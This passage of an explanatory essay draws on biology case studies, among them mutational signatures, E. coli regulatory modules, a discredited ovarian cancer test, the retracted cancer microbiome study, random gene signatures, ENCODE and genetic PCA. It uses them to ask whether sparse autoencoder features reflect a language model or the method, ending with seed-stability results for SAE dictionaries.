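Besides the first pair, a mixed pair, (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), still fits all three tumours. A fourth tumour, such as (0, 20, 80), would be needed to exclude it. Tumours in which one process did nearly all the damage settle which pair is right, and no amount of computing can replace them.

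Real collections of tumours have gaps of this kind. Everall, Tapinos and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive repertoire of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures*, analysed tumours from 10,983 patients in a British sequencing project. Two signatures in the COSMIC catalogue were not active in any of them. One comes from aflatoxin, a poison made by mould on badly stored food, and the other is linked to chewing tobacco. Presumably few of the patients had been exposed to either. Someone with only the British data would have no reason to think these signatures existed.

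The choice of algorithm also matters. *Learning mutational signatures and their multidimensional genomic properties with TensorSignatures* describes a method that also uses each mutation's position in the genome. It found 20 signatures in 2,778 genomes, and 14 of them resembled signatures among the 22 from a standard analysis. That is decent agreement, but six of the new method's signatures and eight of the standard ones had no counterpart. Researchers considered two of the standard 22 to be sequencing errors.

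### From a pattern to a cause

The factorisation returns proportions but doesn't identify what produced them. Researchers could identify the cause of some signatures because they already knew the chemistry. For example, ultraviolet light fuses neighbouring Cs and Ts, which often leads to a T replacing a C. This made it easy to recognise the cause of a signature in skin tumours with many C-to-T changes at such sites.

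APOBEC enzymes were a little harder to identify as a cause. They defend cells against viruses by altering the letter C, and laboratory experiments had shown that many of them prefer a C that follows a T. Nik-Zainal and colleagues found signatures in breast tumours with mutations concentrated at those Cs, and proposed that the enzymes had been altering the cells' own DNA. The researchers could find the pattern without suspecting APOBEC, but they had to know about the enzymes to suggest this explanation.

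Evidence from both patients and chemistry links tobacco smoking to a signature called SBS4, which consists mainly of C-to-A changes. *Investigating the origins of the mutational signatures in cancer* (Boysen, Alexandrov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence from patients. SBS4 is more common in the lung cancers of smokers than in those of people who never smoked, the number of SBS4 mutations rises with the amount smoked, and the association holds in several groups of patients. The signature linked to chewing tobacco is also mostly C-to-A, but the neighbouring letters differ. The two signatures would be hard to tell apart in a table with only the six basic changes.

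Associations like these can mislead, since smokers differ from non-smokers in other ways. Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019) therefore tested suspected causes directly in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*. They exposed human stem cells to 79 known or suspected carcinogens, one treatment at a time, and sequenced 324 genomes. Forty-one of the agents produced a characteristic signature of single-letter changes.

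*Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* explains that every culture, including the untreated ones, contained a pattern very similar to the known signature SBS18, which researchers attribute to reactive oxygen. The team had to subtract this background to see what each agent had done. Without the untreated cells, the team might have concluded that all 79 agents cause SBS18. Researchers who label latents face a similar risk, as with the "language" latents that fired just as reliably on random tokens.

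After the subtraction, the pattern from simulated sunlight closely matched the ultraviolet signature from tumours. The pattern from benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, matched SBS4, and the pattern from aristolochic acid, a plant toxin, matched SBS22. These matches are convincing because the two sets of patterns were obtained independently. An algorithm extracted one set from tumours without any information about carcinogens, and the other came from cultured cells that had never been part of a tumour. The experiment also provides the nearly pure samples that the two-tumour example lacked, because each culture was exposed to one agent and the background was subtracted.

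The 38 agents without a signature are harder to interpret. Some may promote cancer without mutating DNA, and others may leave a signature only in a different type of cell or at a higher dose.

### A toxin made by gut bacteria

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make colibactin, a substance that damages DNA. In 2019 Henry Lee-Six and colleagues found an unexplained signature in healthy bowel tissue. The next year Cayetano Pleguezuelos-Manzano and colleagues repeatedly injected a colibactin-producing strain into organoids, tiny hollow balls of human gut cells, over five months. The cells acquired a signature that resembled the unexplained one, and the same pattern appeared in some bowel tumours. Organoids injected with a strain altered so that it could not make colibactin did not develop the signature.

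This comes close to Woodward's ideal intervention. The two strains were otherwise the same, so hardly anything except the toxin could have produced the difference. COSMIC added two colibactin signatures in 2020, SBS88 for single-letter changes and ID18 for small insertions and deletions.

A reliable label let researchers investigate the unexplained doubling of bowel cancer in people under 50 in many countries over two decades. *Geographic and age variations in mutational processes in colorectal cancer* (Díaz-Gay et al., 2025) examined 981 bowel tumours from 11 countries. The colibactin signatures were 3.3 times more common in patients diagnosed before 40 than in those over 70. In tumours with colibactin damage, ID18 accounted for about a quarter of the small insertions and deletions that helped drive the cancer by disrupting *APC*, a gene that normally restrains growth in the bowel.

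*Colibactin-associated mutations in the human colon appear to reflect anatomy* (Hiatt, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) disputes that colibactin causes these cancers. The researchers sequenced 125 crypts, the small pits in the bowel's lining, from 21 people without cancer and added published data from 15 people with it. The number of colibactin mutations did not differ significantly between people with healthy bowels, those with polyps and those with cancer. In all three groups it was highest in the rectum, and early-onset cancer is concentrated at that end of the bowel.

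Hiatt and colleagues also object to measuring colibactin damage as a share of all mutations. Bowel cells appear to acquire this damage early in life, while other mutations keep accumulating at about 24 a year. If a cell gained 100 colibactin mutations in childhood, they would make up about 11% of its mutations at age 35 but only 5% at 75, even though the exposure was the same.

This is a good objection to the age comparison, but it doesn't explain the link to *APC*. Cancer can start from one cell, so colibactin could occasionally disable the gene without leaving patients with many more colibactin mutations on average. With 36 people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Both teams accept that colibactin leaves these signatures but disagree about what the damage does, so it is possible to know where a pattern came from without knowing whether it matters for the disease.

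### Signatures without a cause

Most signatures have had no experiment like this. Boysen and colleagues counted 146 signatures of all kinds in COSMIC after leaving out known and possible artefacts, and 64 of them (44%) had no established cause. Their totals imply that roughly 30 more entries were known or possible artefacts. COSMIC has issued two updates since then, the latest in May 2026, so the current figures will differ slightly. *A comprehensive comparison of tools for fitting mutational signatures* (2023) reports that the list of single-letter signatures grew from 22 in 2013 to 86 in October 2023.

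An artefact can look just like a real signature. The signature SBS48 came from tumours that researchers later excluded because of poor sequencing, according to COSMIC. Everall and colleagues suspect that several signatures of two-letter changes arise when software slightly misaligns short pieces of DNA. An error of this kind can recur in thousands of tumours, so a large sample doesn't remove it.

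Replication can make researchers fairly confident that a pattern exists without identifying its cause. COSMIC records that a second study has confirmed SBS96, a pattern found in a small fraction of kidney cancers, but still lists its cause as unknown.

Researchers eventually explain some of these entries. SBS30 had no known cause when researchers found it, but according to COSMIC, later experiments tied it to the loss of *NTHL1*, a DNA repair gene. Later work can also weaken an explanation. Some researchers had linked the signatures SBS17a and SBS17b to the cancer drug 5-fluorouracil, but Everall and colleagues found no such relationship. They also found no link in bowel cancer between SBS20 and damage to *POLD1*, a gene for one of the enzymes that copy DNA, though others had reported one.

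The catalogue can also hinder new discoveries. When the algorithm extracts a signature, researchers first check whether existing signatures can account for it. This sensible rule keeps near-duplicates off the list, but it led Díaz-Gay and colleagues to treat one signature extracted from bowel tumours as SBS18. Kazachkova, Otlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined it in *Identification and validation of a previously missed mutational signature in colorectal cancer* and concluded that it was distinct. ecancer's *Study identifies previously missed DNA mutation pattern in colorectal cancer* reports that the pattern had no association with the processes researchers had used to explain it, and that it appeared in three independent data sets totalling 2,616 tumours. COSMIC now lists it separately, with an unknown cause and a suspected connection to errors by the *POLD1* enzyme.

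The unsupervised part of the analysis had worked, and the signature was lost at the naming stage. The same could happen to a latent.

### Bacteria with an answer key

Researchers have a more complete record of what controls the genes of *E. coli* than of what damaged a tumour, because microbiologists have spent decades working out which proteins switch which of the bacterium's genes on and off. These proteins, called transcription factors, attach to DNA near the genes they control. Researchers can check an algorithm's results against a database of more than 7,000 of these links, established by experiment.

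Sastry, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules*, did this with 278 measurements of gene activity, made under 154 conditions. Each measurement covers 3,923 genes and mixes the effects of all the regulators active at the time. To separate these effects, they used independent component analysis, another method for separating overlapping voices. It gives every gene a weight in each component, and chooses the components so that knowing a gene's weight in one helps as little as possible in predicting its weight in the others. Weights can be negative because a regulator can turn genes down as well as up.

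The algorithm found 92 components, which together accounted for 68% of the variation in gene activity. Most weights were near zero, so the team kept only the genes with large weights in each component and called each set a module. It then compared the modules with the database. Sixty-one of the 92, or 66%, overlapped significantly with the known targets of one or more regulators. Another 15 reflected genetic differences between the strains, such as deleted genes, and 10 contained genes with a shared function. The remaining six were unexplained.

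Sastry and colleagues also used the database of known regulators to test the algorithm's assumptions. They tried a method that looks for sparse components rather than independent ones, and its results matched the known regulators significantly less well. Without the database, they could not have told which method was closer to the truth. Sparsity may still be the right assumption for language models, which may be organised quite differently.

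The database seems to have been wrong in some places. Several modules contained genes that it did not list under their supposed regulator. The team measured where two regulators, MetJ and CysB, attach to the DNA, and found binding sites next to all but one of the genes in the corresponding modules. Eleven other genes were on the database's lists but missing from the modules, and the team detected no binding near nine of them.

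They also used the modules to make predictions. In ten new experiments, they changed the bacteria's food to activate 20 regulators, and 15 responded as expected. Most of these experiments targeted two regulators at once, and in two cases the algorithm combined both effects into a single module. This is the same failure as in the earlier French contracts example.

A good match with the database could still give the wrong explanation. Two modules overlapped with the targets of a regulator called PurR. In bacteria without PurR, genes in one module became more active, as they should when a repressor is missing. The other module did not change, so something else probably controls it, even though its label comes mostly from PurR. As with *FTO*, the module was named for where the signal was found, and it took an intervention to show that the name was misleading.

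### Modules that matched nothing

Finding regulators that are not in the database is a more interesting test of the method. Sastry and colleagues added data from an earlier study in which their research group had deleted ten poorly understood transcription factors, and five new modules appeared. Two contained little more than the deleted gene. Two others, named after the factors YiaJ and YieP, contained mostly genes next to sites where those factors bind to DNA. A separate study confirmed the fifth, for a factor called CecR. The algorithm therefore found real groups of genes that nobody had listed, but only after researchers had deleted the right regulators.

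Another module, which had no match at first, turned out to contain genes for the machinery that makes proteins, and its activity rose with the bacteria's growth rate. These findings suggest a plausible function, but the correlation with growth does not identify what controls the genes.

The method has also worked in another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, where *Machine learning uncovers independently regulated modules in the Bacillus subtilis transcriptome* matched 63 of 83 modules to known regulators. More data has not clearly raised the share of modules linked to regulators in *E. coli*. *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain*, published in 2026, used 584 samples from a single normal strain and linked 67% of 115 modules to regulators.

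The number of modules also changes from one analysis to the next, so it isn't a count of the parts in the cell. *Revealing systematic changes in the transcriptome* reports 247 modules from 1,071 measurements, up from 201 in an earlier analysis of a slightly smaller set. The 2026 study found that adding data from mutant strains changed which genes belonged to which module. Some change is expected because the analysis can't detect a regulator whose activity never changes. The results are still fairly stable, since Sastry and colleagues kept 65 of their original 73 modules after adding 80 measurements.

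*E. coli* is also a favourable case. More than three quarters of its genes have two or fewer known regulators, and one laboratory made all the measurements in the 2019 study with the same procedure. Many more regulators act in combination on animal and plant genes, so those genes would be a harder test.

### Could language models have the same checks?

Chemistry helped researchers label the signatures because they could use it to predict what pattern a cause would produce before they saw the tumours. They have no comparable theory of how a network should represent French or flattery, so they have little to compare a plausible latent with except the text that activates it.

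Exposure experiments are more promising. Researchers can't raise the same person both with and without colibactin, but they can train two copies of a small language model on text that differs only in whether it includes French. If a latent appeared only in the copy trained on French, researchers would know where it came from. It might still have no effect on the model's behaviour, as the argument over colibactin and cancer suggests, so they would also need to intervene on the trained model.

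An answer key is the hardest to get. Microbiologists built theirs largely by studying one regulator after another, often with a specific guess in mind, and an unsupervised method then recovered much of it in one analysis. For language models, the unsupervised catalogues came before any answer key. Researchers can write small networks by hand, or train them on artificial data, so they know the right answer in advance. But a method that works on these networks may still fail on a large model, just as success in *E. coli* doesn't guarantee success in human cells.

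## Why did some large biological data sets mislead?

When biologists can't check a pattern directly, they often judge it by how well it predicts something they can check, such as which patients have cancer. But a pattern can predict very well for reasons unrelated to the disease. In 2002, Emanuel Petricoin, Lance Liotta and colleagues reported the best-known example, a blood test for ovarian cancer that seemed almost perfect.

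### A cancer test that detected the laboratory

Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late, when it is hard to treat. Petricoin's team hoped to catch it earlier by running blood samples through a mass spectrometer, which separates molecules by mass and electric charge. Each sample gave about 15,000 readings. The researchers did not start with a guess about which proteins mattered. An algorithm compared samples from 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without, and picked five readings that together separated the groups. The researchers did not identify the proteins behind this pattern. On 116 further samples, the pattern identified all 50 cancers and gave three false alarms among the 66 women without cancer. The study received widespread media coverage and a few thousand citations, according to *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer*.

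The team posted its readings online, along with those from two later experiments, and Keith Baggerly, Jeffrey Morris and Kevin Coombes re-examined them in 2004. Readings that separated the groups in one experiment did not separate them in the others. In one experiment, the laboratory seemed to have changed its procedure partway through. In another, Baggerly and his colleagues could tell cancer patients from healthy women using parts of the readout that contained only noise. Cancer should not affect the noise, so the laboratory had probably processed the two groups of samples differently. According to *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, two groups independently concluded that experimental artefacts might explain much of the pattern. *Serum diagnosis of diffuse large B-cell lymphomas* lists other possible causes, including differences in how long or how carefully the blood had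 been stored.

Testing the pattern on new samples did not protect against the error, because the new samples came from the same study and presumably had the same flaw. Running the samples in random order would have reduced bias from changes inside the laboratory, but not from differences in how clinics had collected the blood.

The original pattern never became a routine test, but in 2009 US regulators cleared a test based on five named blood proteins, some of which were found in similar surveys. Doctors use it to help judge whether a pelvic mass is cancer in women who already need surgery for the mass, so it is not the screening test people had hoped for.

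### Bacteria that were never in the tumours

In 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues searched for microbes in genetic sequences from 17,625 samples, covering 33 types of cancer. They took the short stretches of sequence, called reads, that did not match the human genome and compared them with a database of almost 60,000 microbial genomes. They reported a distinctive mix of microbes in 32 of the cancer types. Most of their machine-learning programs recognised a cancer from its microbes with 95–100% accuracy. The team proposed diagnosing cancer from microbial DNA in the blood.

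Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because the programs relied on microbes that nobody had found in people, including some known only from the ocean or from extreme environments. They checked the raw data and found that the filter had missed millions of human reads per sample. Many draft genomes of bacteria mistakenly contain bits of human DNA, and Poore's database did not include the human genome, so the program counted leftover human reads as bacterial. The original analysis had found an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads in 156 bladder samples, while the new analysis found 36.

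Poore's team introduced a separate error when it adjusted the counts to remove differences between laboratories. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of shrimp viruses. After the adjustment, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value for this genus, about 3.0789, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A program could therefore recognise most adrenal tumours by a number that the adjustment had created.

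To measure the damage, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero, so the counts held no information about cancer type. When they gave the adjusted values to Poore's programs, the programs still identified the typical cancer type with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 90%. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the programs did at least as well as in the original study.

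Gihawi and colleagues could not pin down the faulty step, but suspected that the adjustment had used information about cancer types. Unequal zeros can also arise more innocently. The standard first step of this kind of adjustment converts each count to

log₂(1,000,000 × (count + 0.5) / (total + 1))

where the total is the number of reads in that sample. A count of zero becomes about −1 if the total is one million and −3 if it is four million. If totals differ between cancer types, the zeros will too.

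*Nature* retracted the study in 2024. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* reports that a paper on prognosis and drug response that built on the study was retracted in 2025. More than a dozen studies had reused the original data. The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, citing an independent set of tumours that it said confirmed them. That confirmation, if correct, would support the conclusions but not the 2020 data. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* reanalysed 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types and found that many of the earlier microbial counts were more than 1,000 times too high.

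The retraction doesn't affect the much older evidence that some microbes cause cancer, such as human papillomavirus in the cervix and *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach.

### Random genes that predict survival

Accurate data can also mislead when the pattern found in them is real but so common that finding it means very little. Cancer researchers often study a process in mice or cultured cells, list the genes whose activity changes with it, and check whether the activity of those genes in tumours predicts how long patients live. If this list, called a signature, predicts survival, they conclude that the process matters in human cancer.

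In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (2011), Venet, Dumont and Detours tested whether gene signatures that should have nothing to do with breast cancer could predict patients' survival. One signature came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, and another from the brains of mice that had lost fights. Both predicted survival in 295 Dutch patients. The researchers then drew random sets of genes, matched in size to 1,890 published gene lists from all areas of biomedicine. Of these random sets, 77% predicted survival at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, compared with the expected 5%.

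They also compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes predicted survival.

The reason is probably cell division. Tumours with many dividing cells tend to be more dangerous, and cell division changes the activity of a huge number of genes. To measure this effect, the researchers built an index from the 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissue most closely followed that of *PCNA*, a well-known marker of dividing cells. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes were correlated with this index.

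Even weak correlations add up in a large set. Suppose each gene has a correlation of r with cell division, and the rest of its variation is independent of the other genes. The average of k such genes then has a correlation of

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k)

A single gene that correlates with cell division at r = 0.2 is a poor measure of it, but the average of 100 such genes has a correlation of about 0.9.

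When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for their index, most of the published signatures lost nearly all their ability to predict survival. When they shuffled the index among patients before the adjustment, the signatures still predicted survival, so the adjustment had not simply damaged the data. Some earlier researchers had tried to rule out cell division by deleting the known cell-division genes from their signatures, but this doesn't work when more than half of all genes carry the same information.

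*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the unrelated signatures had fairly small effects, that they came from a single group of patients, and that the test counted associations in either direction, whereas a real signature predicts a particular direction. The last point is fair, but counting only one direction would halve the 77%, which still leaves far more than chance would produce. Venet and colleagues repeated their comparison of the 47 published signatures in a second group of patients, where about 30% beat the best 5% of random sets, down from 40% in the first group.

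Random gene sets do not predict outcomes equally well in every cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a similar test with more than five million random gene sets. Only 1,138 of the sets predicted outcomes in all three groups of patients, and none of those did so in a fourth group. This test was stricter, but it suggests that random genes are much less informative in pancreatic cancer.

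The signatures may still be useful to doctors despite Venet and colleagues' findings. A signature that mostly measures cell division can help identify patients who need more treatment. Some signals also remained after the adjustment, and immune genes improve predictions for certain breast cancers. However, a signature's ability to predict survival did not establish that the process it was thought to represent drives the disease.

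### Is 80% of the genome functional?

Less than 2% of human DNA encodes proteins. ENCODE, an international project, set out to find what the rest does by measuring which stretches cells copy into RNA, which ones proteins attach to, and how cells package them. According to *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*, the 2012 results drew on 1,640 data sets and 147 cell types. ENCODE's researchers announced that they could assign a biochemical function to 80% of the genome, and newspapers reported the end of "junk DNA".

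The measurements were mostly sound, but the definition of functional DNA was misleading. It included any stretch that took part in at least one measured biochemical event in at least one cell type. Under this definition, the percentage of DNA counted as functional can only rise as researchers add cell types and measurements.

Graur, Zheng and Price (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, argued that a function has to be something natural selection maintains, because mutations would otherwise destroy it. By current estimates, selection was preserving less than 10% of the genome, so at least 70% of the genome would have to keep its function indefinitely without selection. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, replied that such estimates assume some DNA has no function, and that DNA controlling genes can change faster than DNA encoding proteins.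 They may be right that 10% is too low, but that would not justify treating every biochemical event as a function.

The geneticist Sean Eddy proposed putting a large amount of random DNA into human cells and measuring it as ENCODE had measured the genome, to see how much activity meaningless DNA produces.

Mike White and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2013, as White explains in *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (The Finch and Pea, 2013). They made 1,300 pieces of random DNA by scrambling real sequences, attached each piece to a gene whose activity they could measure, and put them into the retinas of newborn mice. Most of the random pieces reproducibly changed the gene's activity.

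The same experiment showed how a baseline can reveal real functions. The protein Crx controls genes in the eye by attaching to a short DNA sequence. The mouse genome contains about 6.6 million copies of that sequence or close variants, but Crx attaches to only about 14,000 of them. White's team cut out short pieces of DNA around sites where Crx attaches and around equally good sites where it does not. Pieces from the first group behaved differently from random DNA, but those from the second mostly did not. White writes in *Finding function in the genome part 2* (The Finch and Pea, 2013) that without the random DNA, the second group would also have looked functional, though somewhat less so.

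ENCODE's position became more cautious. In *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014), members of the consortium recommended combining biochemical evidence with evidence from evolution and genetics. In 2020, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* defined a functional element as one that specifies a molecular product or has a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome. The consortium's list of candidate regulatory elements that year covered 7.9% of the human genome. ENCODE's maps have remained useful because a geneticist who finds an unexplained association between a stretch of DNA and a trait can look up which cells use that stretch.

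### Choosing the random DNA

A baseline needs a decision about what to randomise and what to leave alone, and for DNA the answer varies enormously. *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* reports that a long stretch of human DNA written backwards was active in yeast but almost silent in mouse stem cells. Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, used an AI model to predict where cells would start copying DNA into RNA in the human genome and in several scrambled versions:

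| Version of the genome | Predicted start sites |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,258,412 |
| Reversed | 522,771 |
| Shuffled within short windows, keeping adjacent pairs of letters | 444,570 |
| Shuffled over long stretches, keeping adjacent pairs | 17,272 |
| Shuffled within short windows, letter by letter | 8,498 |
| Shuffled over long stretches, letter by letter | 101 |

The real genome has far more start sites than any scrambled version, so Adey and colleagues conclude that noise does not explain most of them. But the reversed genome has about 5,000 times as many as the most thoroughly shuffled one. Thorough shuffling also destroys local patterns in the DNA that could cause meaningless activity, so it probably underestimates the noise. People who compare sparse autoencoders trained on real and randomised networks must similarly choose how much structure to keep in the randomised ones.

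Some of the same researchers have since measured foreign DNA directly. In *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026) studied human cells that contain about 40% of the genome of thale cress, a small weed. The cells copied the plant DNA too, mostly at places unrelated to the plant's own genes, but more sparsely than human DNA. The team concluded that the activity of human DNA is a mix of noise and function. The estimated share of noise depends on the comparison. According to a *New Scientist* report on this work, cited in *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025) on biochemist Larry Moran's blog Sandwalk, non-coding plant DNA had about 80% as many sites where copying starts per thousand letters as non-coding human DNA. That would make most of the human sites noise.

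In Sandwalk's *Pervasive transcription = genes + noise* (2026), Moran also criticises the scrambled-genome study for counting start sites when the debate is about how much of the genome cells copy. By his estimate, known genes take up about 45% of the genome, mainly because they contain long stretches that the cell copies and then discards. Start sites above the baseline need not be functional either. Cai explains in *"Dark" or "Junk"?* (2026) that mutation may favour sequences that happen to work as start sites. Ganley told Cai that further tests could put a limit on how much of the total this could explain, but that the matter would be hard to settle for any particular piece of RNA.

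### Waves without a great migration

Principal component analysis is a common way to summarise a large table of measurements. It finds the combination of measurements that varies most across the samples, then the combination that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (2006), Patterson, Price and Reich credit the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues with first applying it to genetic data.

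In 1978 Cavalli-Sforza's team calculated components from the frequencies of gene variants in European and Near Eastern populations and mapped each one. The first component formed a smooth gradient from the Near East to north-western Europe, which the team interpreted as the trace of early farmers spreading across the continent. Cavalli-Sforza later linked another component, centred north of the Black Sea, to herders migrating from the steppe.

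John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed in 2008 that such maps can appear without any large migration. They simulated populations that exchanged people only with their neighbours, at a constant rate, and got similar gradients and waves. The method produces these patterns if genetic similarity simply falls with distance.

A row of four villages is enough to show this. Suppose people marry only within their own village or the next one, and similarity is 3 within a village, 2 between neighbours, 1 at two steps and 0 at three. After subtracting the averages, as the method requires, the components are:

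| Component | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 | Village 4 | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −1 | 68% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.41 | −1 | 1 | −0.41 | 12% |

The first component is a gradient from one end of the row to the other, which a historian might well mistake for a migration from village 1. The second separates the two ends from the middle. Apart from scale, the values of the first three components lie on cosine curves with half a wave, one wave and one and a half waves. These patterns come from the regular decline in similarity, and no village has a special history.

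More samples would only make these waves smoother. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, therefore built the expected decline in genetic similarity with distance into the analysis, so that what remains is more likely to reflect particular events. But McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, proved that the components depend on how long ago, on average, each pair of genomes shared an ancestor. Even after the correction, they cannot distinguish different histories with the same averages.

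The shapes also depend on the constraints of the method. *Analysis of Population Structure* (Engelhardt and Stephens, 2010) shows that principal component analysis and the popular programs that divide a person's ancestry among a few source populations both factorise the data into two smaller tables, like the method for finding mutational signatures. But principal component analysis and the ancestry programs put different constraints on what those tables can contain, so the first tends to produce gradients and the second mixtures.

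Cavalli-Sforza was largely right about the history. Since 2014, DNA from ancient skeletons has shown that farmers did spread into Europe from Anatolia, and that herders from the steppe followed thousands of years later. But the maps were weak evidence for these events, because similar maps could have appeared without either migration. Principal components are still useful for describing how people differ genetically, and genome-wide scans usually use them to correct for ancestry.

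### Would a hypothesis have helped?

Hypothesis-driven studies make many of the same errors. Most of the breast cancer signatures came from researchers with a specific mechanism in mind. Studies of a single gene have the same problem, because 26% of individual genes in the Dutch data predicted survival at the 0.05 threshold. The candidate genes for depression show that a plausible guess can still be a false positive.

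Cavalli-Sforza also had a hypothesis. In the early 1970s, he and the archaeologist Albert Ammerman had used the dates of ancient farming sites to argue that farming spread steadily across Europe, and they would have expected a genetic gradient if farmers had carried it. The gradient appeared, but ordinary exchange between neighbours also predicts one. It was therefore weak evidence for their hypothesis, because a prediction is good evidence only if it would probably have failed had the hypothesis been wrong.

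Still, a wide search is more likely to pick up artefacts. Suppose careless handling had altered 1% of the 15,000 readings in the ovarian cancer study. A researcher who chose one reading in advance would have had a 1 in 100 chance of choosing an altered one. An algorithm that searches all 15,000 for the best separation will include all 150 altered readings in its search, and it will select them over real signs of cancer if they separate the groups more cleanly.

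But wide data also made the mistakes easier to catch. Baggerly and his colleagues could examine the noise only because the instrument had recorded it. Venet and colleagues could pick genes at random because other researchers had measured nearly all of them. A study of one gene would not have revealed that most other genes predict survival too.

Several of the critics also started with a specific guess, but about the error rather than the biology. Gihawi and colleagues suspected human contamination because earlier work had found it in thousands of bacterial genomes. Venet and colleagues suspected cell division because doctors had used it for decades to predict the course of breast cancer.

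Random baselines depend less on researchers suspecting a particular error, because they can show that a result is unremarkable before anyone knows why. But they catch only errors that also affect the randomised data. Shuffling the labels "cancer" and "healthy" would not have exposed the flaw in the ovarian cancer test, because the two groups really were processed differently, and the test would have performed far better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones. In the microbiome study, the outcome would have depended on when the labels were shuffled. If the adjustment leaked the cancer types into the data, shuffling the labels before the adjustment would have revealed the leak, because the programs would have "recognised" cancer types assigned at random. Shuffling them after the adjustment would have made the false result look even more convincing.

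## Do learned features reflect the model or the method?

Training a sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary, whether or not the network stores anything along the directions in it. If the latents describe the network, they should stay much the same when researchers change something arbitrary, such as the autoencoder's random seed, and change a great deal when researchers replace the network with an untrained one. Before running these tests, it helps to know when the data could have a single correct dictionary.

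### When the data allow only one answer

Disentanglement is the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a data set, such as the colour and size of an object in a picture, without labels. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that if these factors are statistically independent, infinitely many other sets of independent factors, each a thorough mixture of the originals, would produce exactly the same data.

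Suppose two independent factors, s and t, each follow the standard bell curve, and define

u = (s + t)/√2

v = (s − t)/√2

Then u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and anyone who knows them can work out s and t. The same pictures could come from s and t or from u and v, so more pictures would not help anyone decide whether the underlying features are colour and size or two blends of them. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did.

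Unsupervised discovery is still possible under the theorem, but the algorithm needs an assumption that excludes the mixtures, and sparsity can serve as one. Suppose that s and t are each zero 95% of the time, independently of each other. Whenever only one of them is active, both u and v are active. Describing the data with s and t therefore takes 0.1 active factors on average, while u and v take almost 0.2, so a preference for sparsity selects the original pair.

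*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites earlier theorems showing that only one dictionary of a given size and sparsity fits the data exactly under conditions like the following. Every activation must be an exact weighted sum of at most k directions, and no direction in any set of 2k can be a weighted sum of the others. This rules out two different decompositions of the same activation, because subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k directions equal to zero. The data must also include every set of k features occurring together at sufficiently varied strengths.

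Real text is far less rich than this. If 20 of 3,200 features are active at a time, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ possible sets of active features. In the earlier example of French contracts, richness fails because French never occurs without legal language. The theorems also don't guarantee that training will find the unique dictionary. A sparse autoencoder's loss has many local minima, points where any small adjustment increases the loss, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

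### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the random seed affects the features learned. They trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. An algorithm then matched latents between the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

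A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of latents qualified. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Even when nine dictionaries were compared, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a list of the features the model uses.

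In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment whose results look more encouraging. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Their matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same partner.

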